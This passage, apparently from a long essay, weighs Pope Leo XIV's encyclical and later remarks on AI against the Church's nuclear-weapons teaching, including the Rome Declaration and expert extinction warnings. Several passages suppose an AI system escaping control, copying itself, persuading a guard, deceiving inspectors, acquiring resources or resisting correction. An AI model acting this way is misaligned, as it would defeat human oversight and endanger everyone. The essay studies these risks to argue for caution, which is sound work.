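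One of them could be the decision to release a highly capable AI system that can copy itself, since its makers might never be able to recall it. Leo's rule, as he applies it in war, would not forbid a chief executive from releasing the system after a month's thought, because a human being would have made the decision. Someone who fears catastrophe also needs a rule that forbids some decisions no matter who makes them.

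Leo's rule that people must always keep lethal and irreversible decisions in their own hands implies that they must not build anything likely to take those decisions away permanently, because they could then no longer follow the rule in any later case. Leo does not draw this conclusion, and the surrounding paragraphs are about weapons and war, but the rule is one of the best starting points in the encyclical for a Catholic argument against building superintelligence.

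### Neglect, or an attack on the causes?

The encyclical's plain wording supports those who think Leo neglected catastrophic risk. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* notes that the Vatican had already discussed AGI and catastrophic risk in January 2025 and finds the encyclical's language soft in comparison. It suggests that the head of an AI company would probably be quite content with a lecture on data sovereignty and water consumption.

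Leo's defenders can reply that he addresses the causes of catastrophic risk without naming catastrophe itself. He condemns racing, secrecy and concentrated power, all of which make it more likely that someone will release a dangerous system. Discouraging them would reduce that risk even if he opposed them only for their present harms.

We can test this defence by supposing that Leo got everything he asked for. Governments would have ended the race, and a single public laboratory would work slowly, publish its methods, answer to the whole world and train its system on values that ordinary people helped to choose. The danger would be much smaller, because the researchers would have time to look for problems and no reason to hide them. But they might still wrongly believe they had solved alignment and switch the system on. Leo's programme addresses the reasons people have for being reckless,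 but not the possibility that careful people will make a mistake they cannot correct.

The defence also assumes that Leo deliberately addressed extinction through its causes, but the text does not show this. He might have written the same paragraphs without considering extinction, because racing and concentrated power also harm workers and voters.

Whether he names the outcome also matters, because the size of a danger affects how much people should give up to avoid it. Suppose a five-year slowdown would delay new medicines and lead to many deaths. If the only danger were biased software and lost jobs, a government might justifiably refuse the slowdown, compensate the people harmed and fix the software as problems appeared. If there were a serious chance of extinction, the government could not plan to learn from its mistakes, and even a delay that caused many deaths might be worthwhile. Leo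 gives governments good reasons to slow down, but the encyclical doesn't make clear which of these situations he thinks they are in.

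## What did the Church teach about nuclear annihilation, and does it apply to AI?

Leo did not discuss human extinction from AI in *Magnifica humanitas*, but the Church had spent decades thinking about another technology that could destroy humanity. In February 1943, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Pius XII warned the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that an uncontrollable nuclear reaction might be catastrophic for the whole planet. His successors taught how people should respond to such a danger, and their teaching changed on one important point.

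### War by accident

John XXIII issued *Pacem in terris*, his encyclical on peace, in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In the English text from the Holy See (1963), he finds it hard to believe that anyone would deliberately start such a slaughter. He grants that the weapons deter attack but warns in paragraph 111 that war could still begin "by some chance and unforeseen circumstance". In the next paragraph, he calls on governments to reduce their stockpiles together, ban nuclear weapons and agree on "an effective system of mutual control".

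John XXIII did not estimate how likely an accident was, and he had other objections to the arms race. It took money from poor countries, kept people in constant fear and led to weapons tests that might endanger life on earth. The argument from accident is different because it holds even if every ruler is sane and wants peace. A risk that seems tolerable to each government in turn can become intolerable over generations. For example, if the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over fifty years is about 40%.

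He also thought that separate states could not deal with dangers on this scale. In paragraph 137 he argued that worldwide problems need a public authority with worldwide reach. He added that nations must consent to this authority, because if the powerful imposed it, people would suspect it of serving a few.

The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities and their people. The council's *Gaudium et spes* (Holy See, 1965) calls such an act "a crime against God and man himself" and allows no exceptions, even for retaliation.

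They also considered how ordinary leaders might come to commit it. They wrote that having such weapons gives people the occasion to use them, and that "a certain inexorable chain of events" can drive them to atrocious decisions. A president with ten minutes to decide whether a radar warning is real might order a massacre he would never have planned.

The bishops did not settle whether it is moral to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, setting the question aside with the words "Whatever be the facts". But they called the arms race "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity" and said it was not a safe way to keep the peace. They wanted all sides to disarm at an equal pace, by agreement and with workable safeguards, and did not ask any country to disarm alone.

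### What the scientists told the pope

John Paul II visited Hiroshima on 25 February 1981. In *Appeal for Peace at Hiroshima* (1981), he asked whether "the very destruction of humanity is not a real possibility", even if armies used only a fraction of their weapons. He repeated an earlier warning that someone, somewhere, could somehow set off "the terrible mechanism of general destruction".

Later that day, in *Address of His Holiness John Paul II to Scientists and Representatives*, John Paul II (1981) observed that people could once destroy a town or a country, but now threatened the whole planet. From then on, he said, humanity could survive only "through a conscious choice and through a deliberate policy". He warned against developing technology for profit, for power, or for its own sake, "as if one should always do what is technically possible". Forty-five years later, at the launch of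 *Magnifica humanitas*, Christopher Olah described similar pressures on AI companies.

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences began studying nuclear war in 1980 at the pope's request. In October 1981, fourteen scientists met at the Vatican to consider what doctors could do after a nuclear attack. John Paul II (1981) attached their statement to his *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani*, then president of the United Nations General Assembly. The scientists cited an estimate that a one-megaton bomb on a city of two million would kill 250,000 people and severely injure 500,000. If the city had 18,000 hospital beds, about 5,000 would escape serious damage, enough for 1% of the injured. They also described a young man who was severely burned in a car accident in Boston. He received 140 litres of plasma and six operations in one of the world's best hospitals, and died on the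 33rd day.

They concluded that doctors should treat nuclear war like an incurable disease and concentrate on preventing it. John Paul II agreed that "the only possible choice is that of total prevention". This reasoning applies to any disaster that people could not recover from.

He then sent the scientists to tell the governments that had nuclear weapons. *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported on these visits. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, was in the delegation that met President Reagan. The meeting lasted about fifteen minutes, and Reagan did not ask his visitors to sit down. He agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important, but said the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength, which he thought it lacked. Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and Leonid Brezhnev gave the scientists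 more time. Brezhnev said his government was willing to work further with the Vatican on the issue.

The Academy convened a larger meeting in September 1982. According to Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders*, representatives of 36 national academies of science attended, and Soviet and American scientists later explained the result together. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) counted about 50,000 nuclear weapons, equivalent to some three tons of TNT for every person on earth. It warned that such large and widely dispersed stockpiles made their use "through accident or miscalculation" more likely. It asked for verifiable agreements and a promise from every state never to use nuclear weapons first, and urged scientists to work out practical methods of arms control.

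John Paul II thought he could speak about the end of humanity without technical expertise. In June 1982 he told the United Nations that he could not go into the technical side of disarmament. But in a text that the Holy See (1982) published that August, he called the survival of mankind a concern "closely linked with my pastoral mission" and left the casualty figures to the scientists. Leo could likewise have spoken about humanity's survival at the launch of his encyclical and left the technical details to experts.

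### Deterrence on conditions

If destroying a city is forbidden, it is hard to see how nuclear deterrence, which relies on threatening to do so, could be allowed. John Paul II (1982) wrote in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* that deterrence based on a balance of forces "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided that governments treat it as a step towards disarmament and not as an end in itself. He warned that each side, afraid of falling behind, easily turns the search for balance into a search for superiority. He wanted reductions that were "balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled".

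His secretary of state, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, read the message aloud in New York on 11 June. According to Crisis Magazine, the press gallery was almost empty. FCIV's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church*, a guide to the Church's documents on nuclear arms, calls the message the high point of the Church's conditional approval of deterrence.

The US bishops' conference applied this teaching in a country with thousands of warheads. Its pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (USCCB, 1983) held that nations may defend themselves but may never aim any weapon at the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities. The bishops said they were speaking as moral teachers, not technical experts. Like the pope, they accepted deterrence only temporarily and only alongside clear steps towards disarmament.

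Fifteen years later, a group of American bishops recalled how strict the conditions were and concluded that governments had made a temporary policy permanent. A Canadian anti-nuclear group hosts a copy of their statement, CCNR's *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops*. The Church's general teaching had also become less favorable to deterrence. The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, an official summary of Catholic belief from the 1990s, says deterrence "gives rise to strong moral reservations".

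Francis withdrew the permission in November 2017, when he told a disarmament conference at the Vatican that even possessing nuclear weapons deserves firm condemnation. One reason he gave was the risk of an accidental detonation. In Hiroshima two years later, he called both their use and their possession immoral. In a September 2023 message to a conference on the sixtieth anniversary of *Pacem in terris*, he repeated that a world without nuclear arms is "possible and necessary" (Holy See, 2023). He had in mind the war in Ukraine, where there was a "threat of recourse to nuclear weapons" (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023).

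Leo continued this teaching in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica humanitas*, where he calls it a "widespread yet erroneous belief" that security depends on nuclear deterrence. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Cusimano Love (2026) sees "no daylight" between his position and Francis's, and considers the American bishops' 1983 letter outdated. She teaches international relations at the Catholic University of America and advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations. She is probably right about what Leo thinks, but the sentence she quotes does not go quite as far as Francis did in Hiroshima, because someone could deny that security depends on deterrence and still tolerate it for now. Leo's sentence has more authority than what Francis said there, because it is in an encyclical.

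### The same argument about superintelligence

The Church's teaching on nuclear weapons developed over more than half a century, but its main steps form an argument. Each step has a counterpart for superintelligence.

| Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence | Does the step still work? |
|---|---|---|
| A war could kill people in countries that never built a bomb. | An uncontrolled system could kill people in countries that never built one. | Yes, if such a system is possible |
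| An accident could start the war, so good intentions are not enough. | A company with good intentions could release a system it has misunderstood. | Yes |
| Nobody may deliberately destroy a whole population. | Nobody may use AI to do so. | Yes for deliberate killing, but not for a mistake |
| Deterrence is tolerable only on the way to disarmament. | Racing is tolerable only on the way to a joint halt. | Partly |
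| Governments must disarm together, under inspection. | Governments must limit AI together, under inspection. | In principle, though inspection is harder |

The step about accidents is the most useful, because hardly anyone expects a company to destroy humanity on purpose. Suppose companies together release forty very capable models a year, and each model has a one in a thousand chance of permanently escaping control. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes within ten years is about 33%, even though each company could truthfully say its own model was 99.9% safe. These figures are invented, and some people think the real risk is zero. But anyone who accepts a figure close to one in a thousand has the same reason to worry as John XXIII did.

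The council's condemnation of destroying cities is less useful here because it covers acts "aimed" at mass destruction. It applies to a terrorist who asks an AI system to design a plague, but not to the engineers who built the system, or to a laboratory that accidentally trained a lethal one. A Catholic who wants to judge the engineers needs a rule about risk, such as the Catechism's ban on exposing anyone to mortal danger without a grave reason. This still leaves open what reason could be grave enough to endanger all of humanity, when most people have not agreed to take the risk.

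A common defence of the AI race resembles the case for nuclear deterrence. Someone at a careful company may admit that superintelligence is dangerous but argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, much as an American general could have defended his missiles in 1982. By John Paul II's standard for deterrence, the company would have to treat racing as a temporary evil, work openly for an agreement to end it, and try only to keep up with its rivals rather than get ahead. It would fail that standard if it lobbied against rules that would let everyone slow down.

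Even a company that passed would be in a worse position than the general. A missile deters an enemy without being launched, and both sides can hold their fire for decades. To keep up with its rivals in AI, a company has to train more capable systems, and training them is what creates the danger. That race ends when someone builds superintelligence.

The history of the 1982 permission is another reason for caution. John Paul II accepted deterrence as a step towards disarmament, but governments kept the deterrent without completing the disarmament. The Church took 35 years to withdraw its conditional approval. If superintelligence is close, a pope who tolerated the AI race on the same provisional terms might not have time to reverse his position.

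### Where the comparison breaks down

Abolishing nuclear warheads would take away little besides the power to destroy or threaten destruction, but banning all AI systems would do great harm because they help people design medicines and write software. The Church's treatment of nuclear energy is a better model for this part of the problem, since popes have condemned nuclear weapons without condemning nuclear power. Inspectors can tell weapons programmes from power programmes partly by measuring uranium enrichment, which is below 5% for most power reactors and usually about 90% for bombs. Nobody has found a comparable number for AI. Computing power is easy to measure, but engineers keep finding ways to do more with less of it, and researchers do not agree on which test result would show that a system had become too dangerous to train further.

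Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, but private companies are building the most advanced AI. In 1981 the Academy's scientists could reach most of the people who controlled those weapons by visiting four capitals. A similar delegation today would also have to visit company headquarters, and investors could replace some of the executives it met. This complicates the problem, but a treaty could still cover AI because governments can license companies and inspect data centres.

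The most serious difference is the evidence. When John XXIII wrote, people knew that hydrogen bombs worked, and the Academy's doctors could quote a survivor of Nagasaki. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, and experts disagree about whether one would escape control or could kill everyone if it did. John Paul II sent his scientists to the capitals with a statement they had approved unanimously, but a representative group of AI researchers would be unlikely to agree unanimously on a statement about extinction.

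The popes' Cold War teaching on nuclear weapons cannot show that superintelligence threatens humanity, because that is a question about machines. A sceptic is therefore partly right to say that the popes condemned a known danger and that their reasoning does not cover a speculative one. But the teaching does imply that if the threat is real, governments must not dismiss it because disaster is unlikely or because nobody intends it. It would also be odd to demand the kind of evidence that Hiroshima gave, since that would require a catastrophe, which humanity might not survive.

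Nuclear weapons also do nothing by themselves. A warhead cannot copy itself to another country or persuade a guard to leave a door open. Inspectors might have to consider whether a capable AI system is trying to deceive them, a problem they do not have when counting warheads. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore understates how hard it would be to control superintelligence. Preventing superintelligence may be easier than the comparison suggests, because no government yet has one to give up.

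The nuclear precedent is mixed evidence of what papal teaching can achieve. The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 50,000 in 1982, and verified agreements of the kind the popes recommended account for much of the reduction. But nine states still have nuclear weapons more than sixty years after John XXIII demanded a ban, and Cusimano Love points out that none of them is negotiating disarmament.

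### The laureates at Castel Gandolfo

A group of Nobel laureates considered the two dangers together at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held from 14 to 16 July 2026. It opened on Vatican property at Borgo Laudato Si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, south of Rome. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that Leo was staying at Castel Gandolfo that month. One of the organisers was Pugwash, a movement of scientists that has worked against nuclear war since 1957. In Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, says that humanity is at "another historic crossroads", as it was at the start of the nuclear age.

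About 200 people took part, including 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) adds that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for the diocese of Rome, said that no machine or algorithm belongs at the centre of decisions about humanity's survival.

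On the last day, the participants moved to Rome's city hall to sign the Rome Declaration, whose full title is *Humanity at the Threshold*. Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed it. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) lists among them two Nobel Peace Prize winners, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) describes how the participants helped to draft the declaration in working groups. The Vatican hosted the participants, but the declaration is theirs and not an act of the Magisterium.

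The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) is mostly about how AI could make nuclear war more likely. AI in command systems could leave leaders less time to think, cyberattacks could cripple critical infrastructure, and false information could destroy the trust that arms control needs. The signatories say an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time.

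The signatories also address loss of control over AI. They say that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless it can monitor and stop the process. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Without human involvement, the systems may soon become too capable for anyone to correct. The signatories also call for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", supported by verification, and list "ungoverned AI" among existential threats, beside nuclear weapons.

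About twenty Nobel laureates met in Chicago in July 2025, according to *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The University of Chicago reported that they asked for human control over any decision about using nuclear weapons in which AI played a part. By 2026, the laureates' concerns had widened considerably to include AI unconnected to nuclear weapons.

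The Rome Declaration is weaker on loss of control than on nuclear command. The signatories want a treaty for nuclear command, but only "shared mechanisms" for the slowdown. Their rule on self-improvement lets a company proceed if it has the means to stop the process. They do not say who would decide whether those means would work against a system more capable than its monitors. They never mention superintelligence, or that a misaligned system could kill everyone without using a nuclear weapon. "Reckless" is also vague, since every government that puts AI into its command system will say it is doing so carefully.

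Two weeks after the Castel Gandolfo declaration, some of the people building AI asked for something similar. On 29 July, Clarke reports, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Their warning makes the declaration's clause on self-improvement look more practical than it might have seemed at the time.

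### How far the Vatican makes the comparison

Leo drew the analogy himself when he presented *Magnifica humanitas* in May. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". He then said that AI, "in a similar sense", must be "disarmed". Cusimano Love quotes the passage at length and treats it as central to the encyclical's message on peace.

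Leo compared AI to nuclear technology as a form of power that needs public control, but he did not say that AI could destroy humanity as a nuclear war could. He compared a disarmed AI to nuclear energy. That comparison is sensible for AI in general, given its benefits, but poor for an uncontrollable superintelligence, which could serve nobody.

The two dicasteries' *Antiqua et Nova* had come closer in one respect to applying the nuclear teaching to AI, since it cited the council when discussing AI weapons that might threaten human survival. But the nuclear teaching needs little adjustment to cover AI weapons.

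In Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, praised the declaration as an example of Nehemiah's way of building together. He was commending the laureates' cooperation and did not mention what they had written about self-improving systems.

John XXIII used the argument from accident to call for a ban on nuclear weapons, and Francis used it to condemn possessing them. Neither Leo in the encyclical nor the dicasteries in their note applied it to an AI system that nobody had designed as a weapon. A pope could extend it to superintelligence without a new moral principle, but he would first need to be convinced that the accident could happen. He could ask a group of scientists to find out, as John Paul II did in 1980.

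## What has Pope Leo said since warnings of extinction became front-page news?

In September 2026, four months after Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*, several people who had helped build advanced AI warned that it might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the company, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax".

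Leo spoke about AI on three occasions between 24 and 28 September. He read prepared speeches on the first two and answered a reporter on the third.

### Scientists in Rome and diplomats in Paris

On 24 September Leo received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members had carried warnings of nuclear war to four capitals in John Paul II's time. Leo began with hopes for better medicine, stronger food and energy systems and a deeper understanding of the universe, but said that AI's full impact "remains uncertain". He then listed surveillance, manipulation, discrimination and AI's heavy use of energy and water. He said that cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons could bring "new dangers to security and international peace" if developed or deployed without adequate safeguards and human oversight.

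He took nearly all of these risks from the encyclical and cited its paragraph numbers. His mention of development as well as deployment is useful to safety researchers, who worry that a system could do harm before its makers release it. But he applied this point only to cyber capabilities and weapons.

Leo then turned to climate change, where he reasoned more like someone worried about extinction. He said people cannot respond to heatwaves, droughts and floods "only after disaster has already struck" and must move "from emergency response to prevention". The argument is even stronger for a disaster that nobody survives, since a town can rebuild after a flood. Leo did not apply this argument to AI, though he asked for a science that considers its consequences for humanity "from the outset".

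At UNESCO the next day, Leo XIV invited the organisation to be a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future. He said the future depends first on respect for the dignity of every human being. The press reported it as a speech about human worth. The Tablet, a Brooklyn Catholic newspaper, led its report, *At UNESCO, Pope Laments Paradox of Celebrating Artificial Intellegence* (2026), with his complaint that people celebrate AI while human dignity is "discarded". Stanciuc (2026), in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, highlighted his argument that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means, and his warning that people now judge one another by efficiency. Euronews' *Pope* (2026) emphasised the danger of AI becoming an instrument of domination and injustice.

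The two dicasteries had made much the same complaint in *Antiqua et Nova*, and it would still apply if every AI system were perfectly safe. The month's warnings about extinction apparently had little effect on Leo's prepared speeches.

### What the reporter asked

Leo flew home from Metz on 28 September and gave a 23-minute press conference to more than 80 journalists. They also asked him about sexual abuse in the Church, housing in Spain, the far right in Europe and France's new law on assisted dying.

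News agencies paraphrased the question about AI differently. In *Pope Leo XIV says he’s not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*, written for the Catholic agency OSV News, Mares (2026) reports that a journalist asked the pope whether he feared a catastrophe caused by AI, or even the end of the human race. She says he was also asked what the United States and China should do to make their technologies safe. The Associated Press mentions only the question about the two countries, which it paraphrases as what they should be doing to prevent catastrophic risks. The journalist probably asked both questions at once. In both versions, the journalist, not the pope, raised the subject of catastrophe.

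Leo answered that he was not "in panic mode" and added, "I sleep at night". He also said that the concerns of many AI specialists "should be taken seriously" and were not "fake news".

Editors presented these remarks in opposite ways. OSV News put his untroubled sleep in its headline, and anyone who read only that might have thought the pope sided with the sceptics. The Associated Press headline had him contradicting Trump, and Reuters also led with his warning, in a report The Straits Times ran as *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). Readers of either might have thought he was alarmed. Some Catholic outlets reported both his calm and his concern. Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, continued her headline with his remark that "we can't just sit back", and McLellan, in *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news'*,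 added that he "remains optimistic".

The halves are compatible, because one is about Leo's state of mind and the other is about the experts' credibility. A person can be calm about something and still think it dangerous. Leo had said something similar at the launch of his encyclical, when he told people not to fear AI and also to be vigilant.

The political headline is fair if it refers to the content of Leo's answer. Trump had called the fears a hoax and Leo said they were not fake, so he contradicted the president whether or not he meant to. But Leo did not name Trump, and Reuters wrote more cautiously of "an apparent rebuke". ABC News added the disagreement to earlier ones over the war in Iran and migration. Treating the pope's answer as a story about two Americans in dispute makes it easy to miss what he said about AI.

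### "Destroy humanity"

In his full remark about fake news, Leo also rejected the idea, which he attributed to "some", that people were raising the alarm for financial or other benefit. Sceptics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and because strict rules would hurt smaller competitors. This suspicion does not fit Coxon well, since he gave up his job, but it fits better with executives who warn about a technology while selling it. A self-interested warning can also be true, so judging the danger requires looking at the evidence as well as the motives.

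With this remark, Leo committed himself only to the view that the danger is real enough to act on, not to any estimate of the risk. Hubinger thinks the chance of extinction is above 10%, but someone who put it at one in a thousand could also say that people should take it seriously. Leo said that insisting "it's not going to happen" and closing our eyes was "probably not the most responsible way" to proceed.

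Pope Leo said that the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence had begun with the Vatican's own use of AI, but that people in many fields had contacted the Vatican since the encyclical appeared. In The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026), a reprint of the OSV News report, he says the Vatican is promoting dialogue and study so that AI does not reach a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation".

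Leo had said nothing so direct in the encyclical or at its launch. In this sentence he describes AI itself as destroying humanity, whereas in *Magnifica humanitas* he worried mostly about the people who control AI. He also named two dangers together. The first, removing humanity from the conversation, is close to what Francis feared when he warned the G7 about people who depend on the choices of machines. The second, destroying humanity, is what Coxon and Hubinger fear.

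Taken literally, Leo's sentence means that AI must not get to a point where it could destroy humanity. That is a demanding standard, because it would rule out a system powerful enough to kill everyone even if the system had behaved perfectly so far. But he was speaking without a text at the end of a four-day journey, and may not have meant it so precisely.

According to The Dialog, Pope Leo was "relatively optimistic" that people could prevent that outcome, because enough of them were seriously interested. His optimism depended on their continuing to work at it.

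Asked about the United States and China, Leo named neither country. He proposed that political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations meet to look at what was already happening and "what could be down the road". This was a mild proposal, and the two governments had already gone a little further. The week before, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security. Xi had also said that AI should be "always under human control", a view close to Francis's.

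Leo was sharper about Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. He had read that day that Huang claimed to have found a way to build guardrails into AI, and remarked that the same man wanted "no limits placed and no government regulation". The Straits Times reports this as scepticism. Huang's position may be consistent, since a carmaker can fit seat belts and still oppose a law that requires them, but a company that promises safety and rejects outside checks is asking the public to rely on its word. Leo seems to have been applying his argument in the encyclical that a few companies should not settle such matters for everyone else.

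### The speech of 30 October

A month later, Leo addressed AI researchers at a Vatican meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute had arranged. Some of his listeners had spent years warning about superintelligence. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told them he thought they shared a certain unease about the development of AI. He said people recognise the direction they should take but are not doing enough to move forward.

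He then offered five considerations. He did not mention superintelligence or human extinction in any of them, though in the first he came close to discussing loss of control over AI.

**Leo said that AI's future depends on human choices, because human beings develop it.** He said they have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. He warned that people who treat AI as a race may look only at the finishing line and forget those left behind. He added that a reliable system that serves the human person is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

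Russell or Tegmark could have written that last sentence, but it says only which system is worth more and doesn't rule out building the other one. Leo speaks of refusing "applications", which usually means uses, whereas a system that escapes during testing does harm before anyone uses it. His image of the race also differs from theirs. He pities the people who finish last, but if the race ends in an uncontrollable superintelligence, the winner is in as much danger as everyone else.

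**Machines are tools, not persons.** Leo repeated his encyclical's teaching that AI has no experience of its own, and used it to oppose giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. In the English text quoted by Catholic Culture, he warned that doing so risks "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". Suppose a company registered its trading program as a legal person and the program ruined thousands of savers. The savers might have to sue a program with no money, while its builders kept theirs.

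Leo's conclusion that the law should not treat AI as a person could also help people keep control of it. A legal person can own property and sign contracts. If capable systems would tend to acquire resources, as Omohundro argues, denying them personhood would close off one lawful way to do so. Leo's own reason was justice for those whom AI harms.

**Certain decisions must never be delegated.** Leo said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He gave the example of a person reduced to a piece of data on a list or in a border-control database. The list is a "target list" in the English version and a list of suspects in the Italian, so English readers may think first of air strikes and Italian readers of the police. He repeated that AI must be "disarmed", and urged the states due to meet in Geneva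 in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

In the encyclical, Leo had reserved lethal and *irreversible* decisions for human beings. Here he added decisions about freedom but left out irreversible ones, which matter more to anyone worried about the release of a system that nobody can recall. The word "informed" partly makes up for this omission. If developers do not fully understand how their systems work, as Leo accepts in paragraph 98, it is doubtful whether anyone can give the most advanced ones informed oversight. Read strictly, his words would bar such systems from any decision about life or freedom until researchers understood them better.

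**Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.** Under this heading Leo said that justice now includes access to the care, knowledge, tools and opportunities that innovation brings, especially for those most in need, and that AI must not serve only a privileged few. He did not discuss how AI's dangers are shared, but the same principle would apply. If a company's investors would gain most from a powerful system while everyone on earth bears the risk of an accident, the arrangement is unjust even if the accident never happens.

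Leo said that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI and now need institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, treated this need as its main news. In the Italian, Leo was a little more tentative than the headline, calling it "perhaps" the most urgent challenge.

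The most practical of the five considerations is Leo's request that people be able to examine and challenge decisions about the development of AI as well as its use. This would allow an inspector to stop a dangerous project before release. The request belongs to the same tradition as John XXIII's call for a worldwide public authority.

He also asked for appropriate remedies for any harm caused, though no remedy is possible after extinction. Some of the necessary science is also missing, even if many of the ethical principles are known. For example, nobody yet knows how to prove that a company's most capable system would never resist correction. If an international inspectorate required that proof from every company, it would have to either forbid such systems or accept weaker evidence, and Leo did not say which it should do.

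### Teaching, emphasis or questions?

Leo's moral teaching did not change that autumn. The principles in the October speech come from the encyclical, which he cites throughout, and from Francis's address to the G7. His remarks on the plane about the experts' warnings were a judgement about facts and how responsible people should respond to them. Such a judgement may change with the evidence, without any change in doctrine.

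The in-flight answer carries little authority by any of the three tests in *Donum Veritatis*. It was a reply to a journalist, and Leo did not repeat it in October, when he had an ideal audience for it. He also phrased it as an opinion, with "I do think", "I don't think" and "probably". The Vatican has published a transcript of the press conference among his speeches, but that does not make his replies formal teaching. A Catholic who thinks the danger of extinction is negligible disagrees with the pope's opinion but does not dissent from the Magisterium.

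Much of the apparent change came from a reporter's question about catastrophe, which Leo answered by speaking of AI destroying humanity. A month later, in his prepared speech at the October meeting, he returned to responsibility, weapons, justice and institutions. That speech would have been an obvious place to begin if he had decided over the summer to make extinction a theme of his teaching.

The question does not fully explain Leo's answer, because he could have avoided it. He avoided the part about the United States and China by naming neither country. He could also have repeated Francis's January 2024 advice to "set aside catastrophic predictions". Instead, he said it would be irresponsible to close our eyes, which is nearly the opposite.

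Francis gave his advice in a formal message, which has more authority than Leo's remark on a plane. But Leo's encyclical has more authority than either, and in paragraph 14 he warned only against *unfounded* fear, without saying whether the fear of extinction was unfounded. His answer on the plane suggests that he does not think it is, at least when specialists express it. So far, he has said this more plainly to reporters than in any of his prepared texts on AI.

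## How have AI safety advocates tried to persuade the Vatican?

Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell met Vatican officials on 30 October 2026. Campaigners had by then been trying for two years to interest the Church in superintelligence, and technology executives had started eight years before the campaigners.

### The Minerva Dialogues

In 2016 the Vatican invited prominent technologists to discuss the ethics of AI. That meeting led to the Minerva Dialogues, an annual closed-door conference in Rome. Religion Watch reports that the writer Elias Wachtel thinks the dialogues have "set the tone" for the Vatican's engagement with AI (*Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?*). Vatican representatives also met privately with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco, Fortune (2026) reports, but no single body coordinated these efforts until Leo set up the Interdicasterial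 Commission.

The dialogues are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone raised human extinction. Francis did not mention it in his public remarks to the participants in March 2023. He told them that data alone cannot measure a person's value and expressed concern about judges who rely on algorithms, but an executive could agree with him on both points and still train a more powerful model.

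At a Vatican conference on AI in October 2024, Éric Salobir, a Dominican priest who chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, said that people in the industry tended to ask whether an action was legal, not whether it helped human beings to flourish. He thought the Church could put "some drops of this virtue ethics" into their thinking. Tegmark made a much more specific request of the Church at the same conference.

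### Tegmark's two appeals

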